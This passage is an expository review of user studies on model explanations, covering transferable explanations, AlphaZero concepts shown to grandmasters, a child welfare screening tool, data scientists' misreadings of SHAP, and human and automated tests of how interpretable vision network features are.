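Readers also bring what they have learned about other models. Suppose a loan officer who knows the lender's points scheme moves to a competitor, whose scheme is the same except that income counts for 2 points and the payment record for 1, instead of the other way round. If she keeps using the old weights, she will still predict the right verdict for six of the eight combinations of answers. She could work there for some time before noticing her mistakes on the other two, such as the applicant with a clean record, low debts and an income of $24,000.

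In one experiment in *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026), participants learned how a model predicts the risk of one disease, either diabetes or heart disease, and also had to predict the output of a model for the other. Each explanation was a weighted sum that approximated a neural network. In think-aloud sessions with 16 university students, those who received no explanation of the second model tended to mistakenly apply the weights from the first model's explanation. Those who received a separate explanation of each model found it hard to remember both.

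The researchers' solution is to explain the second model by how it differs from the first. For each feature, they show a multiplier κ such that

weight in the second model = κ × weight in the first

In the example of the two lenders, the multiplier κ would be 0.5 for the payment record, 2 for income and 1 for debts. Training pushes as many multipliers as possible towards 1, so that the reader can keep most of what they know and learn only the exceptions. In one pair of explanations, body mass index had a similar influence for diabetes and heart disease, and age was 1.6 times as influential for heart disease as for diabetes. The effect of average blood sugar was 5.1 times smaller for heart disease than for diabetes and in the opposite direction, so a higher value lowered the predicted risk of heart disease.

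The researchers then tested 400 people online on either disease risks or air pollution. Participants who saw how the two models were related generally did best at predicting the second model's output and recalling how the weights differed, but they did not find these explanations significantly easier to use. The researchers rewarded accurate answers, and the session took a median of 71 minutes, so less motivated readers might have gained less.

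The method worked less well when the second model used different variables, such as weight and height in place of body mass index and blood pressure. The explanation then needed a grid of numbers to translate one set of variables into the other. In think-aloud sessions with 14 students, two who saw the grid, one from nursing and one from public administration, did not understand it. In the online test with 222 people, the related explanations still helped with air pollution. For health risks, participants predicted the second model's output about equally well with related and separate explanations. Relating a new model to a familiar one can save effort, but only if the relation is simpler than the new model.

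Prior knowledge of a model also differs from prior knowledge of its subject, and the two can conflict. A participant who had learned the multipliers correctly would say that high blood sugar lowers the risk of heart disease, and would get full marks for understanding the model. A doctor would probably distrust that multiplier, because diabetes is a well-known risk factor for heart disease. The experiment measured how closely people followed the explanation, so the doctor's doubt would have earned no credit.

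### Teaching chess grandmasters new concepts

Researchers can change what the same people know instead of comparing different groups. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tried this with four grandmasters in a study of AlphaZero.

AlphaZero chooses a move with a neural network that evaluates positions and a search that looks ahead. For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction **v** in the network's activations that separates the two:

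**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

Here **z**⁺ is the network's activations at a position on the preferred line, and **z**⁻ is its activations at a corresponding position on a rejected one. Many directions can satisfy such conditions, so the method favours those with few non-zero entries. A direction that meets them is a candidate concept, roughly something that AlphaZero's plan leads to and the alternatives lack.

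Many candidate concepts will be useless to people, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same type. They also compared AlphaZero's games with games between people, and kept concepts that were harder to express using the network's representations of the human games. The first test uses the weaker network as a proxy for a human student, but people may not be able to learn every concept that a network can learn from examples.

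The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions without help. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and the lines of play that supported them. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first.

The researchers did not have to put the concepts into words, because the grandmasters worked from examples and presumably formed their own idea of what the positions had in common. Their ability to do this depends heavily on their background. A grandmaster can see at once what each side is trying to do in a line of ten moves, whereas a beginner would have to treat every move as a separate fact.

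Four players are too few to show much more than that such teaching may be possible. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in one experiment out of 16. There was no control group, so practice with the format or easier positions in the final stage could also explain some of the gain.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters understood the concepts or had come to trust AlphaZero's style. A player who has just seen several strange but successful moves may become more willing to choose one in the next position, which would raise agreement with AlphaZero even if the player hadn't grasped when such moves work. A control group could test this by studying equally surprising moves that illustrate unrelated concepts. If the players who had studied the right concept still did better, a greater willingness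 to play strange moves could not alone explain the difference.

### How seldom researchers test background

Medicine should be one of the best fields for such comparisons, because hospitals employ students, residents and specialists who look at the same cases. Of the 82 healthcare studies in the review, 25 had participants with different levels of knowledge and experience, but only five of those analysed how the differences affected the results. Four other studies also examined the effect of experience, bringing the total to nine of the 82 (11%).

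Researchers neglected participants' knowledge of AI even more. Across the 82 studies, they did not specify what most of the 116 groups of participants knew about AI. Only nine groups definitely had knowledge of both medicine and AI. Eight studies involved people with personal experience of the condition, and only three of those examined how these people dealt with the explanations.

The review probably understates how often researchers compare medical staff with the general public, because it excluded 18 papers whose participants had no knowledge relevant to the task. But it gives a fair picture of how rarely they compare one kind of clinician with another. Such comparisons are rare partly because the studies are small, with 34.5 participants on average. A study of that size with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if the difference is about one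 standard deviation. Half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. In studies that small, a finding of "no significant difference" between residents and specialists is compatible with a large effect of experience.

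## Studies of practitioners at work

Few workplaces have enough specialists for a large experiment, but researchers can still learn a lot by watching a few specialists closely. They can discover problems that nobody would have thought to test for, such as a label that readers take to mean the opposite of what the designer intended.

### Child welfare screening

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. These screeners work in teams to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. They spend five to ten minutes on each report, mostly going over the details.

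The county was introducing a model that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years and converts that likelihood into a score from 1 to 20. The model is a weighted sum of 461 features, trained with LASSO, a method that sets many of the weights to zero. Researchers usually call this kind of model interpretable.

In a practice session, three teams discussed old cases with only the score to help them. They tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their own judgement, and one team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly. The researchers then designed five screens of additional information. They dropped one, which showed similar past cases, because the screeners feared it would encourage biased decisions. Thirteen screeners and 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience tested the other four on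 up to seven cases each. The table gives the share of case analyses in which participants called each screen helpful.

| Screen | What it shows | Screeners | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case details | How much each variable raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if facts about the child were different | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Distributions | What past children with a given score had in common | 20.5% | 8.0% |
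| Overall importance | Which variables matter most to the model in general | 0% | 0% |

The two groups agreed about which screen helped, but people without screening experience said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners.

### One-hot encoding

Even the popular screen confused people at first, partly because of how the model represented age. A weighted sum can only use numbers, so its designers have to convert categories such as age groups. One-hot encoding does this by replacing a category with a yes-or-no variable for each possible value, exactly one of which is true for any child. The Colorado model included the child's age as a number and also variables such as "child is less than 1 year old" and "child is between the ages of 1 and 3". These age-group variables are useful for prediction because risk may not rise or fall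 steadily with age.

Sibyl calculates each variable's contribution with SHAP, a method that divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the variables. For a weighted sum, if the variables are treated as independent, this comes to

contribution = weight × (this child's value − average value)

where "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0. With imaginary weights and averages, the explanation for a two-year-old might look like this:

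| Variable | Value | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of child | 2 | 7 | −0.02 | +0.1 |
| Child is less than 1 | False | 0.1 | +2 | −0.2 |
| Child is between 1 and 3 | True | 0.2 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Child is 4 or older | False | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is correct, but together they are confusing, because the child's age seems to hardly matter, being between 1 and 3 seems to matter a lot, and not being a baby counts separately in the family's favour. The sandbox had a related problem, because a user could make the child less than 1 year old while leaving "between 1 and 3" true. One participant was unsure whether the other variables would change automatically.

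The researchers solved this by merging related variables on the screen and adding up their contributions. If they merged all four rows in the example, the screener would see a single entry for age with a contribution of +0.7. The model and its score stay the same. They also replaced "true" and "false" with plain statements, so "child has siblings: false" became "child does not have siblings".

**Risk and protective factors.** In machine learning, a feature makes a positive contribution if it raises the prediction. For screeners, a higher risk score is bad news, so they could easily take "positive" to mean lower risk. They already spent much of each discussion weighing "risk factors" against "protective factors", listing them side by side. The researchers adopted these terms and this layout, and called the variables "factors" because screeners knew that word better than "features". Laboratory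 tests of naming found only modest effects on accuracy, but the worst names in those tests were meaningless, and a misleading name could do more harm.

### Whether the variables mattered more than the model

Zytek and colleagues conclude that interpretable variables may matter most to people who use a model's predictions. Variables with no clear bearing on risk, such as the parents' missing dates of birth, often confused screeners, and many of the screeners' reasons for trusting or distrusting a prediction concerned particular variables. In their later paper on interpretable features, Zytek and colleagues add that converting data back into a form people understand is as essential as converting it for the model.

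The study shows that choosing a simple type of model is not enough to make it interpretable. It does not establish that the variables mattered more than the model's structure, because everyone used the same model and the evidence for this claim is participants' comments. The screeners had little time and almost no interest in how the model worked, so they had few chances to be confused by its structure. The first version's size also drew complaints. It listed more than 400 factors, so the researchers switched to showing only ten by default.

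The researchers also did not measure whether Sibyl improved decisions. To protect privacy, they combined real descriptions of abuse reports with artificial data, so there were no true outcomes to compare the decisions with. Combining the two may also have caused some of the confusion, since participants noticed discrepancies between the report and the tool.

The comments suggest why a useful model might not change many decisions. In 13 of 41 comments explaining why they trusted a prediction, screeners said that the score or its explanation agreed with their own view. But a prediction is most valuable when the screener has missed something, and then it will differ from the screener's view.

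### Misplaced trust among data scientists

The screeners had no technical training, but people with such training also misread explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then planted those problems in a public data set about incomes and watched 11 other data scientists explore it. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the people who earned over $50,000 with the average age, 38. A model trained on the data therefore learned that being exactly 38 made a high income much more likely.

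Each participant received one of two tools at random. One displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a reader can inspect the curves one at a time. The other used SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees.

Only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt about the spike at 38. Three noticed that two features contained the same information about education, and one noticed that several names referred to the same type of employer. Yet the participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the spike, could not explain it and still decided it made sense. Another was satisfied after finding that averages in the data agreed with SHAP, but this check could not have revealed the problem because the false ages were also in the data.

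Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Two people, by contrast, largely stopped relying on their tool when it explained things less clearly than they had expected.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but did not consider it significantly less ready for use. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model's readiness above the middle of the scale.

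Only 2% to 6% of participants, depending on the type of chart, could accurately describe what its scores represented, and about half did not understand the scores at all. This is a demanding test, since someone can see which bar is longest without knowing its unit. But many participants mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes, which could affect almost any conclusion they drew.

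Participants who used the GAM read the charts more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP. This is some evidence that the simpler form is easier to interpret. But the tools also drew their charts differently, and one SHAP user complained about incompatible scales. The researchers rightly describe the result as a comparison of two particular tools.

Experience helped participants read the charts. More experienced participants were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call the correlations (−0.17 and −0.27) strong, but experience accounts for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence. Some experienced participants even cited their experience as a reason to trust the model without examining the explanations closely.

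Technical training also covers some concepts better than others. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who used a tool that weighs evidence for and against a prediction. Most used it successfully, but they struggled with prior class probabilities, which are how common each outcome is before considering the evidence (in the naive Bayes example, the 50% of borrowers who repaid). The paper recommends good tutorials even for experienced users. Tutorials may not be enough, though, since Kaur and colleagues also gave them to their participants.

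### Domain users and machine-learning experts

Automated machine learning software tries many combinations of data preparation, algorithms and settings, then recommends a model. A doctor could use it to build a model without a data scientist, but would still have to judge whether the model was any good. In *XAutoML*, Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2022) asked 36 people what information they would need to trust such a system. The participants ranked 24 cards by importance. Sixteen described themselves as data scientists, 11 as domain experts and 9 as researchers in automated machine learning.

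Nearly everyone put the model's performance first. Domain experts cared more than the others about what the columns in the data meant. Researchers in automated machine learning cared more about how the system had searched for models and chosen their settings. Data scientists cared less about descriptions of the data, because they would always examine it themselves before building a model.

The groups differed significantly on only eight cards. Of the 72 possible comparisons between pairs of groups, chance alone would make three or four significant at the usual threshold. The researchers list 13 significant differences, so some are probably real. But a job title was a poor guide to what most people wanted. More than half of the participants were proficient in at least two of the three areas, and Zöller and colleagues suggest treating each area as a separate scale instead of sorting people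 into types.

The same 36 people later tried a tool that displayed this information. Participants without machine-learning knowledge mostly looked at performance and at a simple model that approximated the complicated one. Experienced users paid more attention to the algorithms and the data preparation steps. However, participants without domain expertise received a data set at random, so they had less reason to check whether the model's use of the variables made sense.

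Before using the tool, people with less machine-learning knowledge tended to claim a better understanding of the model (a correlation of −0.33). When asked about this, they repeated the model's purpose instead of describing how it behaved. For example, someone might say that a loan model "decides who will repay" without mentioning income or debts. After seeing the simple approximation and the performance figures, most domain experts rejected the model the software had recommended.

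Average agreement with the statement "I understand what the proposed model does" rose from 3.03 to 4.34 out of 5 with the tool. But everyone had first used a basic version with little more than text and a performance chart, so some of the gain might have come from practice or from having almost any set of charts. Participants also solved 96% of the tasks that required finding information in the tool, which is better evidence that they could read it.

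Vocabulary also caused problems here. The tool used "recall" for the share of actual cases that a model detects, while some participants knew this as "sensitivity", the usual term in medicine. They had the knowledge they needed but had to translate the term first. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025), making the output of automated machine learning interpretable to non-experts is still an open problem.

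### Recent studies of clinicians

In medicine, designers have sometimes chosen a more complex model because of what users wanted. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a system that predicts premature births, as well as deaths among kidney patients. The designers had considered decision trees, but clinicians rejected a single risk score because it did not show how a disease had developed, so the designers chose a neural network that could follow a patient's risk from visit to visit. The network is harder to simulate than a small tree, but its output is closer to how clinicians think about a patient.

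Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and students, assessed five cases with AICare and five without it. They reported less mental effort and more confidence with the system, but their accuracy was about the same, so the added confidence was not clearly an improvement. Senior clinicians interacted with the system more than juniors did and took slightly longer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians were challenging the system's reasoning, while juniors were using it to structure their own.

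The interviews support this account, but differences in familiarity with AI could also explain the interaction counts. Four of the five participants with up to five years of clinical experience used AI frequently or daily, while none of the eight with more than ten years used it more than occasionally. Senior clinicians may have clicked more because they knew more medicine, or because they were less used to such tools. To separate these explanations, a study would need to include senior clinicians who often use AI and junior clinicians who rarely do.

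Recording participants' backgrounds can't show what difference background makes if they all have the same one. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) reports the specialty, workplace and AI experience of 14 clinicians in Bangladesh. They preferred a combined explanation to single methods in 30 of 42 responses. All of them had less than five years of clinical experience, so the survey can't show what more senior clinicians would prefer. It also measured preference rather than understanding.

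Clinicians' preferences also depend on what they are doing. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave an average rating of 4.5 to charts of the features that mattered most to a model overall. They gave only 3.1 to LIME's explanations of single predictions, which approximate the model near one case, and criticised them as too technical. The child welfare screeners, who were deciding what to do about a particular child, never called overall importance helpful, though they had said that such a chart might be useful for training. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were also more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on typical examples.

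## Human tests of the features a model has learned

The screeners and clinicians mostly interpreted models using named variables. A neural network's internal features have no names, so researchers first have to find out whether people can tell what a feature responds to. They usually show people examples that activate the feature strongly, then test whether those people can recognise the same pattern in new material.

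### Intruders and labelled concepts

An early test of this kind looked at topic models, which summarise a collection of documents as a set of topics, each a list of words with probabilities. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Jonathan Chang, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed people five of the most probable words in a topic and one intruder, a word improbable in that topic but common in another. In the list "loan, bank, debt, violin, mortgage, credit", nearly everyone would pick "violin". When people can't find the intruder, the topic probably has no theme they recognise.

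Researchers had usually compared topic models by how well they predicted the words in documents kept out of training. Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model by asking people to find intruders, words that didn't belong in a topic. People found them least often in topics from the kind of model that generally predicted best, so better prediction did not make topics more readable.

*Network Dissection* (David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues, 2017) rated image networks without asking people to judge each feature. The researchers used a collection of images in which people had already outlined many concepts. For each unit of a network, meaning one output channel of a layer, they compared the parts of the images that activated the unit with the outlined areas. They counted a unit as a detector of a concept if the overlap was large enough, and ranked networks by the number of such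 units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that the result depends on which concepts the collection includes. A unit gets no credit for responding to an obvious pattern that nobody outlined.

### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could predict which images activate a unit in a network. Participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, and had to say which of two new images also activated it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Photographs helped participants more than artificial images that a program had optimised to activate the unit.

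Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this task to compare nine image networks. They had some reason to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret, because a network with more units might need less superposition, so each unit might respond to fewer unrelated things. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. For each network, at least 63 people who passed quality checks judged a random sample of about 80 units.

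When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Most differences between networks were not significant. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from roughly 60% to 85% and showed no relation to how well people did with photographs.

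This fits the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, in which extra dimensions did not make the features less crowded. But the comparison doesn't isolate size, because the nine networks also differed in design, and those trained on 400 million images learned from captions instead of category labels. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. They also could not test the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion parameters, because its developers had not released it.

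The figure of 80% overstates how easy the units were to understand, because both new images came from the extremes of the unit's range, the easiest version of the task. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested two of the networks with images from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and almost to 50% when the examples were artificial images. Units that were easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones. People had apparently learned what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about how it responds to ordinary images.

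### Neurons and dictionary entries

Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to show people. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used the same task to compare neurons with directions from a learned dictionary. They learned the dictionary with non-negative matrix factorisation instead of a sparse autoencoder. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest.

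In the original task, people could sometimes find the answer by recognising categories. If the weakly activating images all showed monkeys, for example, a participant could rule out a new image of a monkey without knowing what the unit responded to. In two of the three experiments, the researchers therefore chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. They admit this only partly solved the problem. The table gives average accuracy for the 392 participants who passed the checks.

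| Network | Task | Neurons | Dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Original | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with dictionary entries than with neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage was greater in deeper layers. The entries also influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did. But the comparison favoured the dictionary, because the researchers tested neurons without selecting among them, whereas each entry was the dominant one of ten learned from images that already had something in common. The result shows that the images that activate a neuron most strongly often contain a clearer pattern than the neuron itself represents, but a typical entry in a dictionary for the whole layer might be harder to recognise.

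The choice between neurons and dictionary entries also affected which network looked more interpretable. ResNet50 was 3.6 points ahead of VGG16 with entries, but the difference was not significant with neurons. ResNet50's entries were spread over more neurons, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign of greater superposition, so testing its neurons one at a time would make it look less interpretable than it is. The larger network was not the more interpretable one in this pair, since VGG16 has 138 million parameters and ResNet50 has about 26 million. ResNet50 is also more accurate, despite its smaller size.

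### Correct answers without informative examples

In their 2026 paper, Colin and colleagues measured how well people could do the original task by elimination. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the nine strongly activating ones with nine from the middle of the unit's range, which contain little or no information about what activates it. Anyone relying on the strong examples should then have scored 50%. Participants scored significantly higher, at 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together.

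The two baselines also differ, so raw scores from different networks are not directly comparable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above its baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

The reversal depends on subtraction being the right correction, however. If people can solve some trials by elimination or luck, only the remaining trials can reveal whether they understood the unit. The usual correction for guessing therefore divides the gain by the room above the baseline:

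(accuracy − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and about 57% for ViT-B/32, which are nearly the same. The control experiment is good evidence that a three-point difference on this task means very little, but weaker evidence that the transformer is more interpretable.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that had no wrong image to eliminate and used them to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B are *supervised*, meaning they learned from images with category labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many later uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with accompanying text. ViT-B is about the same size as the foundation models, and ViT-S is smaller.

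The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's final layer, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. They then chose one image for each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction for each image. Some features were important for several images, so this gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

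For each feature, participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that strongly activated it, along with nine heatmaps that marked where in the photographs the feature was active. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. The other group wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the checks.

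Each click is scored by how active the feature is at the clicked point compared with the rest of the photograph. The least active point scores 0, a point of average activity scores 50, and the most active point scores 100. Between these points, the score rises in proportion to rank. For example, if 80% of the photograph is less active than the average, a click on a point more active than 90% of the photograph is halfway in rank between the average and the maximum, so it scores 75.

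Someone clicking at random would not usually average 50, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. In this example they would average 35, because most of the photograph is below the average. The more concentrated a feature is, the worse random clicks tend to score. A score of 50 therefore means slightly different things for different features.

Descriptions are scored on two measures. *Plausibility* is the similarity between a description and the most active parts of the nine photographs, calculated with CLIP, which places words and images in a common space. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives each model's median score on the first three measures and its average confidence rating.

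| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The plausibility result doesn't depend on using CLIP as the judge, because both supervised models still scored higher when six other programs replaced it. The pointing result is less robust. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S.

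The tests may also have favoured the supervised models, which had learned to predict categories that people had chosen. The researchers selected, illustrated and tested all the features with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into such categories. Some features of a model trained on broader data might be clearer in other kinds of image.

The instability of sparse autoencoders doesn't explain the overall pattern. A second training run produced close matches for 50% to 84% of the features, depending on the model. When the researchers used only the matched features, no model's pointing score changed by more than 3.3 points.

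Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, too, how well people felt they understood poorly predicted how well they did.

### Locality and agreement with human categories

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the six models that might explain the differences. The best predictor was *locality*, which is how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small part of the image. Its correlations with pointing, plausibility and agreement were 0.91, 0.99 and 0.82. This makes sense because a feature active only on a dog's ear gives people something definite to point at and name, while a feature active over half the image leaves them guessing what those regions have in common. The scoring rule probably doesn't explain the pointing result, since random clicks score worse on concentrated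 features.

Agreement with people's broad categories also predicted the scores. The researchers compared the models' and people's judgements of similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one data set, the correlations with the three scores were 0.84 to 0.85, but on a second they were only 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. If a model's broad categories are roughly like people's, its features are more likely to match things people have words for. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, did not predict the scores. One possible reason is that the models differ little in this respect, as other researchers have found.

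Performance on other tasks did not significantly predict the scores either. A classifier can add up thousands of features, so a diffuse feature that nobody could name may be as useful to it as a clear one. But these results can't rule out a substantial trade-off between performance and interpretability, so Colin and colleagues go too far in calling the two largely orthogonal, meaning unrelated. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The correlation between classification accuracy and pointing was −0.48, and by a standard approximation the data are compatible with anything from −0.93 to 0.54. For performance at dividing images into regions, the correlations were −0.54 to −0.77.

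The positive findings are also fragile. The researchers calculated more than 30 correlations and found seven significant, where chance would produce one or two. But the three interpretability scores are correlated with each other, so the seven results are far from independent. The researchers also acknowledge that locality and agreement with human categories may be correlated, in which case data from six models can't show which one matters. They describe the figures as rank correlations, but ranking six models without ties can't produce 0.91 or 0.99. The published p-values match ordinary correlations, which one unusual model can strongly affect.

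Some evidence from individual units counts against locality. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people did when tested on it. They tested neurons and did not ask people to locate a pattern, so both results may be right. A correlation between the averages of six models also need not hold among the features of a single model. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) again reports that broad agreement matters more than fine agreement, but it comes from the same group and uses the same kind of pointing task.

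A better test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without an incentive for local features. The closest comparison is between DINOv3 and DINOv2. DINOv3's training encourages local features, and it scored 8.6 points higher at pointing, but the two models also differ in other ways.

### An automated substitute for human raters

Tests with people are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new images, they calculate its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the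 weakly activating ones. If the result is *d*₁ for the correct image and *d*₂ for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*d*₁ − *d*₂)))

where the constant α sets how much a difference in similarity counts. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of images.

The automated scores closely matched the 2023 participants' scores, with a correlation of 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for individual units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human scores would limit any measure to about 0.82 for individual units. They also used the method to pick out the easiest and hardest units in two networks, then tested them on 236 new participants, who did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the predictions were made before anyone had tested the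 units.

However, the score predicts how well people do on the forced-choice task, including when they find the answer by elimination. It can also be high for units that are useless to the network. An untrained network with random weights scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour.

With this method, the researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Colin and colleagues found a similar correlation, −0.48, between accuracy and pointing in six transformers. The two studies used different tasks and features, but together they make a moderate negative relation more likely than none.

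Nearly all the networks had many units that were easy to interpret, so most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. Wider layers tended to have higher scores, as expected if extra units reduce superposition, but width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth.

An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference in interpretability between a network's original units and features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. This conflicts with the human results on dictionary features, though the dictionary methods differed. In Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of a language model, dictionary features were much easier to interpret than neurons, but one of the researchers did all the rating.

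Others have built similar substitutes for human tests. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) checks a computed index against human results from the forced-choice task. Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) continue the work on automated tests in *AutoPsych*. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores features for *clarity*, meaning how easily a person could see what a feature's examples have in common, and separately for whether the examples contain several distinct meanings. It compares these scores with people's judgements.

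### The valley of confused abstractions

The results so far suggest that more capable image networks are no easier to interpret, and perhaps harder. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, had conjectured a more complicated relation in a graph he drew for a talk in about 2017. In the graph, very simple models are easy to interpret, but interpretability falls as models become somewhat more capable, rises as they approach human ability, and eventually falls again. The low point before the rise is the "valley of confused abstractions". The idea is that a model this weak can't represent the right concepts, so it relies on a mixture of poor heuristics that are more complicated than the right concepts would be.

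In a forum discussion, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah lists the observations behind the graph. A model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer, but very hard to understand if it has one. Larger convolutional models are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, a network from 2012, has quite a few interpretable neurons, and InceptionV1 seems better still. He calls the observations unsystematic and warns against taking the graph too seriously.

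None of the human tests included models as simple as the digit recognisers, so they can't confirm the first half of the curve. They do provide evidence about what happens after InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Most of the networks in the 2023 study were more accurate than GoogLeNet, but none was more interpretable, and the automated scores of the 835 networks fell as accuracy rose. If interpretability does rise out of the valley, the rise had apparently ended by GoogLeNet, even though later networks were considerably better at the same task. The low scores of the foundation models would fit the final fall, in which models develop concepts that people lack, and Colin and colleagues suggest something similar. DINOv3 is a partial exception, because it is one of the most capable of the six but was much easier to interpret than DINOv2.

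Zimmermann and colleagues also scored a ResNet-50 after every pass through its training data. The score rose steeply to about 0.93 during the first pass, then declined over the remaining 99 as the network's accuracy improved. The conjecture predicts the reverse, a fall followed by a rise. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors of colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. This is only indirect evidence about the conjecture, because a large network early in training is not the same as a small network that has finished training.

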